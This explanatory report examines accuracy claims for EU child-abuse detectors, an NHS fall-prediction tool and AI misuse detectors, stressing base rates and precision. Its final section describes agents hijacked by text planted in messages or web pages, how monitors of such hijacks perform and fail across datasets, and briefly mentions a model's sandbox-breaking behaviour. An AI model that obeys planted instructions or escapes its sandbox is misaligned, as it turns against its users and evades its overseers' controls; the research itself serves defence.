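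To find known abuse images, software such as PhotoDNA, a free Microsoft tool, reduces each image to a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. The largest hash database belongs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation to which US companies must report abuse they find. In 2021 it held more than four million image hashes, and two experts had approved each one. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, a guide by a children's rights group, says such tools can recognise an image even after someone has resized or cropped it.

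A new image has no hash in the database, so a classifier has to estimate how closely it resembles confirmed abuse images. This is much harder than matching hashes, because the classifier may have to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, or an abuse image from a family's bath-time photo.

Grooming detectors work on text. Microsoft's tool, developed with several other companies under the name Project Artemis, rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. Each company chooses the probability at which a conversation goes to a human moderator. In a diagram of the method, Microsoft treats sexual talk between two adults as no cause for concern, so the tool often has to infer the speakers' ages before it can classify what they write.

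### The source of the 88%

The Commission wrote that Microsoft had reported 88% accuracy "in its own deployment of this tool in its services", but cited no source for the figure. For the tool itself, it cited an announcement by Microsoft (2020), whose text the company has since removed as out of date.

According to CRIN, Microsoft recommended "against reliance on this figure when discussing EU policy". The figure came from a single English-language technique, while the EU has 24 official languages. Microsoft had trained the technique on a small set of known grooming cases. Neither the Commission nor CRIN gives the number of conversations in the test, the share that were harmless or the threshold.

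Without those details, the 88% figure could describe very different systems. Suppose 100 in every million conversations involve grooming. If 88% is the precision in real use, there are 12 false alarms for every 88 true ones. If it is the accuracy on a test set, where the software correctly classified 88% of grooming conversations and 88% of harmless ones, the same performance on a million real conversations would produce 88 true alarms and about 120,000 false ones, more than 1,300 for each true one.

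The Commission seems to have assumed something close to the first reading. The 88% is the only grooming figure in its annex, so the "around 90%" in the main text may be the same number rounded up. In *Leak on chat control*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, drew attention to a leaked record of internal discussions. According to him, the Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for grooming to have no criminal relevance. The charity Terre des Hommes also repeated the 88% in a factsheet, crediting the Commission and calling it an "accuracy rate" before human review.

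EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the Commission had used claims from Meta and Thorn without independently verifying them. It said an information request by its German member, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, had confirmed this. Thorn, which describes itself as a non-governmental organisation, sells detection tools and developed the image classifier with the 99.9% precision figure. After a journalist requested documents about the Commission's meetings with Thorn, the European Ombudsman (2024) found maladministration in the Commission's handling of the request and regretted its refusal to give wider access to four of the documents.

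Responding to a critical study for the European Parliament, the European Commission said it had "fully shared" the accuracy rates in its annex. The annex reported 80% recall for Thorn's classifier, which means that it misses 20% of abuse material, although EDRi complained that the assessment did not reveal how much it misses. But the annex omitted the false-positive rate and the make-up of the test set, which readers would need to estimate how the classifier would perform on ordinary messages.

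### From a test set to a billion messages

Developers usually test such classifiers on enriched sets, where abuse images are far more common than in ordinary traffic. If half the images in Thorn's bench tests showed abuse, 99.9% precision and 80% recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. The study for Parliament describes a hypothetical platform with a billion messages a day, 10,000 of them containing abuse material. There, the same classifier would correctly flag 8,000 messages and wrongly flag about 800,000, so its precision would fall from 99.9% to about 1%.

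To keep its 99.9% precision there, the classifier could raise only eight false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 125 million. A test would need hundreds of millions of harmless images to establish a rate that low.

The table shows how the number of false alarms per billion messages depends on the false-positive rate, with recall fixed at 80%.

| Messages with abuse material | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
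|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (0.001%) | 0.1% | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 (0.001%) | 0.001% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 44% |
| 1,000 (0.0001%) | 0.1% | 800 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 (0.0001%) | 0.001% | 800 | 10,000 | 7.4% |

The system in the first row would be 99.9% accurate, the figure given in the Commission's infographic, but more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

The first row also uses the Parliament study's false-positive rate of 0.1%, which the study called optimistic. This rate is a share of all messages, whereas the 0.1% in the Commission's impact assessment is a share of flagged images. The study assumed its rate rather than measuring it on Thorn's classifier.

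Matching known images avoids most of this problem. At PhotoDNA's claimed rate of one false alarm in 50 billion images, a platform that handles a billion images a day would average one false alarm every 50 days. The study, which the Parliament's research service published as EPRS (2023), accepted that tools for known material are accurate but concluded that tools for new images and grooming are substantially less accurate.

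A service can also raise the base rate by searching fewer people. According to the impact assessment, some companies run a classifier only on accounts where they have already found a known image. If 1% of the files on those accounts showed abuse, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 89%, compared with 0.8% if it ran on the whole platform. But the restricted search would find nothing on the accounts of abusers who had never shared a known image.

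### Company figures from real use

Companies have published some results for matching. Microsoft's *CY2024 EU CSAM Interim Regulatory Report* covers more than 9.6 billion items the company scanned worldwide in 2024, using only hash matching. Microsoft reversed its decision on 22 of them, or about one in 436 million. This is over 100 times PhotoDNA's claimed false-positive rate but still extremely low. Reversals are an imperfect measure of errors because they leave out mistakes nobody noticed and may include correct matches to images that turned out to be legal.

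EDRi cites a LinkedIn report that only 41% of the content PhotoDNA identified as known abuse material on the platform in 2021 was correctly identified. At the claimed error rate, LinkedIn would have had to scan about 50 billion images for each false alarm, so chance matches could hardly explain the other 59%. Either the matching was looser than the claim implies, or LinkedIn's reviewers judged some images in the database differently from the people who had added them. EDRi doesn't give the number of files, so the percentage may be based on very few.

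The temporary law, which took effect in 2021, was supposed to produce better evidence. It requires companies to report on their scanning each year and the European Commission to assess the results. For its first assessment, the Commission had reports from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X. These companies mostly relied on hash matching, so their results provide little evidence of how accurately classifiers detect new images or grooming.

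The second assessment, which the European Commission published in 2025, had to consider false-positive ratios and whether the scanning was proportionate. Breyer quotes the Commission admitting that companies had not used the standard reporting form and that national data were "fragmented and incomplete". A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft later said the Commission had not clearly answered whether the scanning was proportionate.

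### What police counts measure

Critics often cite police figures instead. EDRi (2023) discusses 4,192 reports that NCMEC referred to the Irish police, who confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found 99,375 (48%) not criminally relevant under German law. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU but also receives these reports, the federal police have put the irrelevant share at about 80%.

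The Irish figures show why none of these percentages is a detector's error rate. Of the reports, 20% were right, 11% were wrong, and 69% fell into neither group. A critic could therefore say that only 20% were right, while a supporter could say that only 11% were wrong.

A report can lack criminal relevance for several reasons:

- The software or a reviewer made a mistake, for example by flagging a photo of children on a beach.
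- The image is what the software was looking for, but it is legal in that country. EDRi gives the example of a 15-year-old above the age of consent who sends a topless picture to her partner.
- The image shows a crime, but the report does not contain enough information to establish an offence or identify a suspect.

EDRi counts pictures that teenagers share consensually as false positives. That is reasonable when judging the harm to the people reported, but a more accurate classifier would flag more of these pictures unless it could also recognise consent. NCMEC checks only some reports and applies American definitions when it does, so it can correctly forward material that a European prosecutor has no reason to pursue.

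Police counts can also make a detector look better than it is, because some companies' staff remove its mistakes before sending reports. The counts also combine reports from all companies. Meta supplied 85% of NCMEC's reports in 2022, so a national percentage mostly reflects Meta's practices.

### The case for scanning and the critics' reply

Supporters' best evidence is that these reports have helped police find abused children. The impact assessment describes a German boy and girl whose father had abused them 42 times before an online service detected the images, and a network of abusers in Sweden from which police rescued 11 children. New images matter especially because they often show ongoing abuse, so a detector that misses them may leave a child with the abuser.

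ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, compares the software to a metal detector, which responds only to metal. The comparison suits hash matching better than classifiers. People searching for coins with a metal detector also dig up many bottle caps, and classifiers likewise produce false alarms. For new images, ECLAG relies on human reviewers to sort the true alarms from the false ones, and the Commission also planned for people to check every flagged image and conversation of this kind. The IWF, a British charity that supplies companies with data on known images, warned in *Study ‘risks decades of progress’ in fight against child sexual abuse online* that criticism of the proposal could obscure how well matching already works.

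The Parliament study rejected human review on this scale as unfeasible. It estimated that a person needs about 10 seconds to check an image, so a million false alarms a day would require 400 reviewers, or more likely 800 after allowing for weekends, holidays and training. But on the study's own figures there would be 125 false alarms for each true one, so reviewers would find one abuse image for about every 21 minutes of checking, which many people would consider worthwhile.

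The stronger objection is that strangers would review a million wrongly flagged private messages a day, including intimate pictures and, if the service also searched for grooming, conversations between teenagers. According to Breyer, the leaked record confirmed that companies would not have to check the software's reports before passing them to a new EU centre, so innocent people's messages could leave the company before anyone there had looked at them. EDRi adds that police may keep a person's data even after establishing that an image is innocent.

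Some critics would object even to a detector with no false alarms. Breyer quotes a 2023 opinion by the legal service of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The legal service saw a serious risk that courts would find the proposed orders incompatible with the essence of the right to privacy, because software would screen every user of a service whether or not they had any link to abuse.

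### The law in December 2026

The temporary law lapsed in April 2026 after Parliament declined to extend it. In July the EU allowed the companies to scan voluntarily again, as CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that the new temporary regulation runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

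The permanent law is still under negotiation. By June, the Council wanted companies to be free to scan all users, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning of suspects only (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private messages (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). In November, at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, with prior approval. The negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, and their next meeting is due on 8 December.

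There is no final text, and the disagreements reported in November were about whom and what companies may search, not about a maximum error rate. The Commission's 2022 plan did not set a maximum either. It called for technology that limits errors "to the maximum extent possible", with certification by independent experts and publication of error rates.

The plan suggested testing detectors of known images on a sample in which a specified percentage is abuse material. A detector should correctly identify a comparable amount. This test mainly measures recall, the share of abuse images that the detector finds. In a sample of 10,000 images, 1,000 of them showing abuse, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise only about nine false alarms. The same rate would produce about a million false alarms on a billion messages.

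## The 97% accuracy claim for predicting falls in England, 2023–2026

In March 2025 NHS England announced the national rollout of an AI tool that "can predict a patient's risk of falling with 97% accuracy". Unlike the European Commission's 99.9%, the 97% cannot be traced to a published source. NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* gives no period, population, threshold or source for the figure. Neither NHS England nor Cera, which developed the tool, appears to have published a study that supports it.

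Cera provides home care, mostly on behalf of the NHS and local councils. Its carers record each client's condition in a phone app, and software uses these records to estimate the client's risk of falling and alert staff.

### From 83% to 97%

Cera launched the tool in August 2023. Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023) reported that the tool could predict a fall up to a week ahead. *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk*, a November 2024 conference abstract by Heger, Windle and three colleagues, all of whom worked for Cera, reported the same 83% accuracy for falls within seven days and also gave the recall. It did not give the precision, the base rate or the number of people in the test.

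| Date | Who gave the figure | Accuracy | Period | Recall | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cera, at the launch | 83% | Up to a week | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| November 2024 | Cera, in a conference abstract | 83% | Seven days | 61% | Not given | Not given |
| March 2025 | NHS England | 97% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

*Use of AI software that predicts falls and illnesses*, a news agency story in The Independent, is the closest thing to a source for the 97% figure. It credits the figure to Cera's pilots and mentions two, in July and September 2023, with 800 and 2,254 patients. If those pilots produced the 97%, it is odd that, more than a year later, Cera was still reporting 83%. The two figures may describe different versions of the tool, thresholds or periods, but nobody has publicly explained the change.

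### Who repeated the figure

The trade press reported the new figure within days. Digital Health's *Nationwide roll out of AI tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025) opened with the 97%, although the same outlet had reported 83% at the launch. Social Care Today's *NHS rolls out AI tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025) called the tool "97% accurate", and *New AI fall prediction tool being rolled out across the NHS* (Alexander, 2025) cited a "97% accuracy rate". Patient Safety Learning repeated the claim on its website for people who work on patient safety. Medical Device Network also repeated it, but attributed it to the NHS.

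NHS England wrote that the tool predicts a patient's *risk* of falling with 97% accuracy, while The Independent reported that it predicts *falls* with 97% accuracy. Taken literally, the first claim is about calibration and the second is about yes-or-no predictions. Cera's 83% appears to describe yes-or-no predictions, since the company reported it alongside recall, and the calculations below treat the 97% the same way.

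The 97% figure seems to have spread no further in government. Stephen Kinnock, the care minister, and Vin Diwakar of NHS England both praised the tool in the announcement, but neither quoted the figure. Diwakar called the tool "a perfect example" of what the government's forthcoming 10 Year Health Plan would encourage. The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026), which set out the plan's expected costs and benefits, mentioned neither Cera nor fall prediction in its chapter on digital technology and AI.

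In June 2026 a health minister answered a parliamentary question about AI and falls without mentioning Cera. She cited independent evaluations of other technology, including a smart lamp for care homes (Merron, 2026, *Social Services*). The omission is weak evidence of doubt about the 97% figure, because the question concerned residential care and Cera works in people's own homes.

### What 83% accuracy and 61% recall imply

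The precision depends on what share of Cera's clients fall in a given week, which Cera has not published. NHS England estimates that about 30% of people aged 65 and over, and about half of those aged 80 and over, fall at least once a year. If the risk were the same every week, the weekly base rates for these groups would be about 0.7% and 1.3%. People who need care at home are probably frailer than average, so weekly rates of 2% and 5% are reasonable to try.

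At a 2% base rate, 200 of every 10,000 clients fall during the week. With 61% recall, the tool catches 122 of them and misses 78. An accuracy of 83% means 1,700 errors, so the other 1,622 are false alarms. Precision is 122 out of 1,744, or 7%. The same calculation at a 5% base rate gives 17%. In both cases the tool is less accurate than always predicting "no fall", which would be right 98% of the time at the 2% base rate and 95% at the 5% rate.

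These results assume that falls were as common in Cera's test as in everyday use. If falls were more common in the test, the false-positive rate would be lower than calculated here. Falls can't have made up half of the test cases, because missing 39% of them would have produced more errors than 83% accuracy allows. But if they made up 30%, the false-positive rate would be 7.6%, and precision at a 2% base rate would be 14%.

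In a second abstract, *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures*, Heger, Windle and colleagues reported that clients in the moderate- and high-risk groups had "up to a 6% chance" of falling in any given week. If those groups are the ones the tool flags, its precision is at most about 6%. The two abstracts are then consistent only if the weekly base rate is about 1.7% or lower, again assuming that the test set resembled everyday use.

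An early pilot suggests the opposite. LBC's *AI could cut the number of elderly people falling at home* (2023) reported 29 falls among 134 patients in the fortnight before the pilot began, or about 11 falls per 100 patients a week. This rate counts falls, not people, so a few patients who fell repeatedly could have raised it. Cera may also have chosen patients at high risk.

### What 97% accuracy allows

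Without the recall, the 97% fixes only a range for the precision. It means 300 errors in every 10,000 predictions.

A tool with 97% accuracy makes 300 errors in 10,000 predictions. At a 2% base rate, its precision could be anywhere from zero, if it misses all 200 falls, to 40%, if it catches them all. At a 5% base rate, it must catch at least 200 of the 500 falls, and its precision is lowest, at 62.5%, if it catches all 500 and raises 300 false alarms.

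| Weekly base rate (assumed) | Accuracy of always predicting "no fall" | Precision at 83% accuracy and 61% recall | Possible precision at 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.5% | 0–25% |
| 2% | 98% | 7% | 0–40% |
| 3% | 97% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 17% | 62.5–100% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 77–100% |

If the fall rate is exactly 3%, a tool with 97% accuracy is only as accurate as always predicting "no fall", and half its alarms are right whatever its recall. At lower fall rates most alarms are wrong, and at higher rates most are right. The 97% figure could therefore describe a tool that is less accurate than always predicting "no fall" or one that far surpasses Cera's earlier results. The fall rate, which would distinguish between these cases, is missing.

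At a 5% base rate, Cera's 2024 figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. On the favourable reading, 97% accuracy would need a ratio of at least 32. New data or a better model might explain some of the difference, but an eightfold increase within a few months would be remarkable.

Accuracy could also have risen without any improvement in the model. Suppose that at a 2% base rate Cera raised the alarm threshold, so that recall fell from 61% to 17% and the false-positive rate from 16.6% to 1.4%. Accuracy would rise from 83% to 97%, but the tool would miss 83% of falls instead of 39%. Predicting falls over a day instead of a week could also raise accuracy. A weekly base rate of 5% is about 0.7% a day, so always predicting "no fall" would be more than 99% accurate.

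### NHS England's other figures

NHS England also announced that the tool flags up to 5,000 high-risk cases a day and prevents up to 2,000 falls and hospital admissions. If each prevented event had its own alert, 40% of alerts would have to lead to a prevented fall or admission. Even if precautions never failed, this would require a precision of at least 40%.

Cera estimates that its precautions reduce falls by 20%. If they worked equally well against other causes of admission, preventing 2,000 events a day would take 10,000 correct alerts, twice the total number. One alert might count twice if it prevented both a fall and the resulting admission. Even if every successful alert did so, all 5,000 alerts would have to be correct. NHS England claimed a much larger reduction in hospitalisations, "up to 70%", but gave no source for that either.

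The figure of 2,000 a day was probably a projection. The Independent reported that Cera hoped to prevent up to 250,000 falls and 500,000 hospital admissions a year, a combined total of about 2,050 a day. Alexander wrote that NHS England "hopes" to prevent around 2,000 a day. The announcement itself, however, presented the figure as something the tool was already achieving.

Other figures show how ambitious that hope was:

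- England had about 210,000 emergency admissions for falls among people aged 65 and over in 2022–23, or 575 a day, according to Merron. The hoped-for 500,000 would cover infections and other illnesses too, but it is still more than twice that number.
- Cera's carers make about 66,000 visits a day. Even if every visit were to a different client, and every client had a 6% weekly risk, there would be only about 560 falls a day, fewer than the number Cera hoped to prevent.
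- In their second abstract, Heger and colleagues estimated that the tool could prevent 602 hospitalisations a year among Cera's 16,000 patients, fewer than two a day.
- They valued those 602 hospitalisations at £5.5 million, or about £9,100 each. NHS England put the savings at more than £1 million a day, which at that price would pay for about 110 admissions.

Cera's hopes were for a wider rollout, while the figure of 602 covered only falls among existing patients, so the two need not match. But a reader of the announcement could not have told a projection for the whole country from a measured result.

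### Whether the alerts prevent falls

A tool can predict falls well and prevent none of them if nobody acts on its alerts or the precautions don't work. Prevention can also make a good predictor look less accurate, because an alert that helps a client avoid a fall counts as a false alarm.

Cera's evidence that the tool prevents falls comes from comparing falls before and after it was introduced. In the first pilot, the 134 patients had 29 falls in the fortnight before and 23 afterwards. An early claim that falls had dropped by 20% comes from this pilot, but a difference of six falls could easily be due to chance.

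The later study, in Heger and colleagues' second abstract, was larger, covering 614 patients at ten Cera branches over six weeks. Staff received daily alerts, added tasks to patients' care and promptly reviewed their care plans. Falls dropped by 20%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (reported p = 0.00003).

Other explanations remain. If branches concentrated on patients who had recently fallen, many of those patients would have had fewer falls in the following weeks anyway. The season, staffing or the way carers recorded falls may also have changed, and the care plan reviews might have helped without the predictions. Cera could have dealt with most of these problems by introducing the alerts at a randomly chosen half of the branches and comparing them with the rest. No controlled evaluation of the tool appears to have been published.

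Results for similar tools elsewhere are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of AI and patient safety, describes one system that slightly reduced falls at first but had no consistent long-term effect, and another whose reduction was not statistically significant. A third did better than a control group.

### Fall predictors with published results

Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Birmingham took a more open approach with eFalls, a calculator that uses family doctors' records. It estimates the chance that someone aged 65 or over will go to an emergency department or be admitted to hospital with a fall or fracture within 12 months. The University of Leeds' *Using NHS data to predict patients' risk of falling* reports that the researchers tested eFalls on records from Wales and England. The announcement gives no headline accuracy figure, but it includes the outcome,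 the period and the counts. Of more than 750,000 people, almost 35,000 had such a fall or fracture, a base rate of about 4.7%.

NICE's *Falls* (2024), a draft evidence review for its guideline, covers eFalls and ten other studies of health records. The eFalls sample it lists has 2,389 people who fell and 79,296 who did not. Always predicting "no fall" would be 97.1% accurate in that sample. The match with Cera's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that when falls are this rare, a predictor can be 97% accurate without identifying anyone who will fall.

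NICE's review also includes a study of American care homes in which choosing by accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong tool. Thapa and colleagues compared a machine-learning model with the Juniper score, a conventional risk assessment. About 5.5% of the residents in their full sample fell within three months. The last two columns apply that base rate to the published recall and specificity.

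| Tool | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 0.85 | 71% | 15% | 21% | 84.0% |
| Juniper score | 0.62 | 35% | 12% | 15% | 85.4% |

The machine-learning model predicted twice as many of the falls, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. The Juniper score still had slightly higher accuracy because it raised fewer alarms. NICE rated the evidence from this study low or very low quality, partly because the researchers may have known who had fallen when they chose the predictors.

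A companion review in NICE's *Falls* (2024) covered 34 studies of 15 simpler screening tools, such as timing how long a person takes to stand up and walk. According to the review, a person wrongly labelled low risk may miss out on help and fall. Wrongly labelling someone high risk burdens them with unneeded treatment and can take a place from someone who needs it more.

The most recent survey of machine-learning models, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting Future Falls* (2026), found 28 studies of older people living in the community. The models predicted falls over periods from three months to seven years, so none is directly comparable with a forecast for the coming week. Only seven studies assessed calibration. Using PROBAST, the reviewers rated every model at high risk of bias.

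Ten of the models had an average AUROC of 0.79, but the reviewers calculated that a model's AUROC in a new population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.99. Small studies contributed to this spread. The highest AUROC in the review, also 0.99, came from a study of 134 people, 14 of whom fell.

The reviewers counted only one model that had undergone external validation. Kuspinar and colleagues had developed it with data on 126,703 Canadians, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 in the original data to between 0.55 and 0.58 in the external data. Despite the large sample used to develop it, the model was barely better than guessing.

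Some of the best figures in the review also appear to come from test sets enriched with people who fell. Wan and colleagues reported 92% accuracy and 95% precision for people with sarcopenia, or age-related muscle loss. Their recall of 89% and false-positive rate of 5% would produce those results if half the people in the test fell. Only 23% of the cohort did, which would reduce precision to 84%. That would still be excellent, although nobody has tested the model on an outside population.

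The results of Ye and colleagues' study of 265,225 people in the US state of Maine are closer to what a health service might expect. About 1.6% had a recorded fall within a year. The AUROC was 0.81 and the precision was 11%, about seven times the base rate. An official would find 11% much less impressive than 97%, but it is the share of people flagged who went on to have a recorded fall.

### The case for using Cera's tool

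Cera's tool would still be useful if its precision were low. At a 2% base rate, the 2024 figures mean that 17% of clients get an alarm, including 61% of those who will fall. A manager with limited time for care plan reviews would do much better starting with that group than choosing clients at random.

False alarms also do little harm here, unlike those that lead to a fraud penalty or an involuntary hospital admission. According to The Independent, a carer who receives an alert can check that the client has had enough to drink, that walking aids are within reach and that the way to the toilet and kitchen is clear. The carer may also visit more often or contact the family.

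By a rough calculation, the precautions could be cheap. Suppose 6% of flagged clients would fall within the week and the precautions prevent a fifth of those falls, as Cera's study suggests. Staff would prevent one fall for about every 83 clients flagged. If the precautions take five minutes per client and staff time costs £25 an hour, preventing one fall would cost about £175. Cera values a hospitalisation at £9,100, so the precautions would pay for themselves if one in 50 of the prevented falls would have put someone in hospital. If carers had to repeat the precautions every day, about one in seven of the prevented falls would need to have led to a hospitalisation.

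This case depends on the 20% reduction being real, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A simpler alternative needs no prediction: a carer who is already in the house could clear the path to the toilet for every client. The tool is more useful for deciding who gets scarcer help, such as extra visits or a full review of the care plan, where precision matters more.

### Evidence standards for care technology

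In May 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* acknowledged that much of the evidence on care technology comes from suppliers and that studies measure outcomes inconsistently. People in the sector had told the department that buyers often rely on suppliers' demonstrations and word of mouth.

The department has commissioned NICE to write an evidence framework for digital care technologies, which it expects to publish in spring 2027. The framework will advise developers on what evidence to produce and help councils and care providers compare products. Merron also promised new standards for care technologies, including those for falls, within a year.

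A useful framework for fall predictors would require the base rate, period, threshold, recall and precision, as well as a controlled comparison before anyone claims that a product prevents falls. The department has not said whether it will require any of these. The framework is meant for people who produce or buy technology, so it may not affect what NHS England puts in a press release.

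## AI misuse detectors and dangerous-capability tests, 2023–2026

Cera's 97% figure came without a base rate, a period or a threshold, but readers knew that it described a system for predicting falls. AI developers' safety figures come from three different kinds of measurement, and a reader who finds them in one document can easily assume they are all error rates.

| What someone measured | Example | What a reader needs to interpret it |
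|---|---|---|
| How well a detector finds misuse in heavy traffic | An AUROC of 0.879 | The base rate, recall and false-positive rate |
| How often a model misbehaves in tests | 3.1% of scenarios | How testers chose the scenarios, and how many they ran |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability | A score on a virology test | Evidence that the score reflects the danger |

### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

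An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service. An attacker can make an agent work for them by planting text in a message or web page that the agent reads. Security teams can look for such hijacks by running a detector over records of their agents' actions.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. In real use, the share of sessions that are successfully hijacked is unknown but probably small.

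The researchers then tested several detectors themselves on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions from AgentDrift, a computer-generated dataset. One detector was a simple statistical model that used the names of the tools an agent called and other features of its behaviour. The model's AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacks, it caught 77.1% of them and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions.

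On that test set, about 80% of the detector's alarms were right. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be right, with about 12 false alarms for each true one. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
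| Neural network that reads the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Word-frequency model that reads the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | At least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, run on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |

The neural network's AUROC was only slightly higher than the statistical model's, but its precision was three times as high because it flagged far fewer harmless sessions. The word-frequency model raised no false alarms, but 825 harmless sessions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so the researchers could say only that its precision was at least 77%.

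The word-frequency model's near-perfect AUROC fell to 0.520 on AgentDojo, a second collection with records of real AI models at work, where guessing would score 0.5. The model had learned how AgentDrift's text was generated rather than how a hijacked agent behaves. No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance.

AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needed no training on either collection. It did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930, but its false-positive rate was 17.3%, so its precision at a 2% base rate would be only 9.6%. Running the same monitor on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave a precision of 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift at the same base rate. The false-positive rate was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, so a rate measured in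 a test can't be assumed to carry over to real use.

A detector's precision depends partly on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The statistical model flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure and report precision at several stated base rates between 1% and 10%.

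These results do not show how commercial products perform, because the researchers mostly tested detectors they had built themselves. They also scored each session only after it had ended, so their recall figures include hijacks that a team would discover when the agent may already have sent money.

### Defences against deepfake callers

A criminal can now use AI to imitate a company director's face and voice on a video call and ask an employee for an urgent payment. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) calculated what a defence against such calls would achieve at different base rates, assuming it stopped 90% of attacks. The table gives their results for 100,000 calls or other interactions.

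| Base rate of attacks | Legitimate interactions left alone | Attacks stopped | Needless interventions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

These systems are hypothetical. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision about as much as a tenfold increase in attacks would. A company could also raise the base rate by checking only the interactions where a criminal has the most to gain, such as requests for large transfers.

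Ho and colleagues count an attack as stopped only if the employee does not make the payment. A detector can identify a fake voice and still fail to stop the attack, because the warning comes too late or the employee ignores it. The defence may also get credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. When a caller impersonated a Ferrari executive, the recipient exposed the fraud by asking a question that the real executive could have answered. Ho and colleagues therefore want defences compared with a control group that has none, a comparison that Cera's evidence on falls lacked. They also ask governments and buyers to require that claims such as "99% accurate deepfake detection" include the base rate, threshold and test conditions.

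### Alarm rates and estimates from AI companies

AI developers run misuse detectors on their own services but seldom publish the detectors' precision. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some requests, such as certain cybersecurity questions, to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

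That 5% is an alarm rate, the share of all sessions with an alarm. It is neither the false-positive rate nor the share of alarms that are false, but it does limit the precision:

precision ≤ base rate / alarm rate

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is limited because true alarms can't outnumber the sessions with real misuse. If safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions and 1 session in 1,000 involves real misuse, precision is at most 2%. If 1 session in 10,000 does, it is at most 0.2%.

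A fall in the alarm rate is also hard to interpret alone, because it can be the same size whether or not the safeguards still catch every dangerous request. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a later version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 450. If the new ones still catch all 20, precision has risen from 2% to 4.4% with no loss of safety. If they catch only 9, precision is still 2% and recall has fallen by more than half.

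OpenAI has used detection to estimate base rates among ChatGPT users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warned that unsafe conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. In a footnote, it said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

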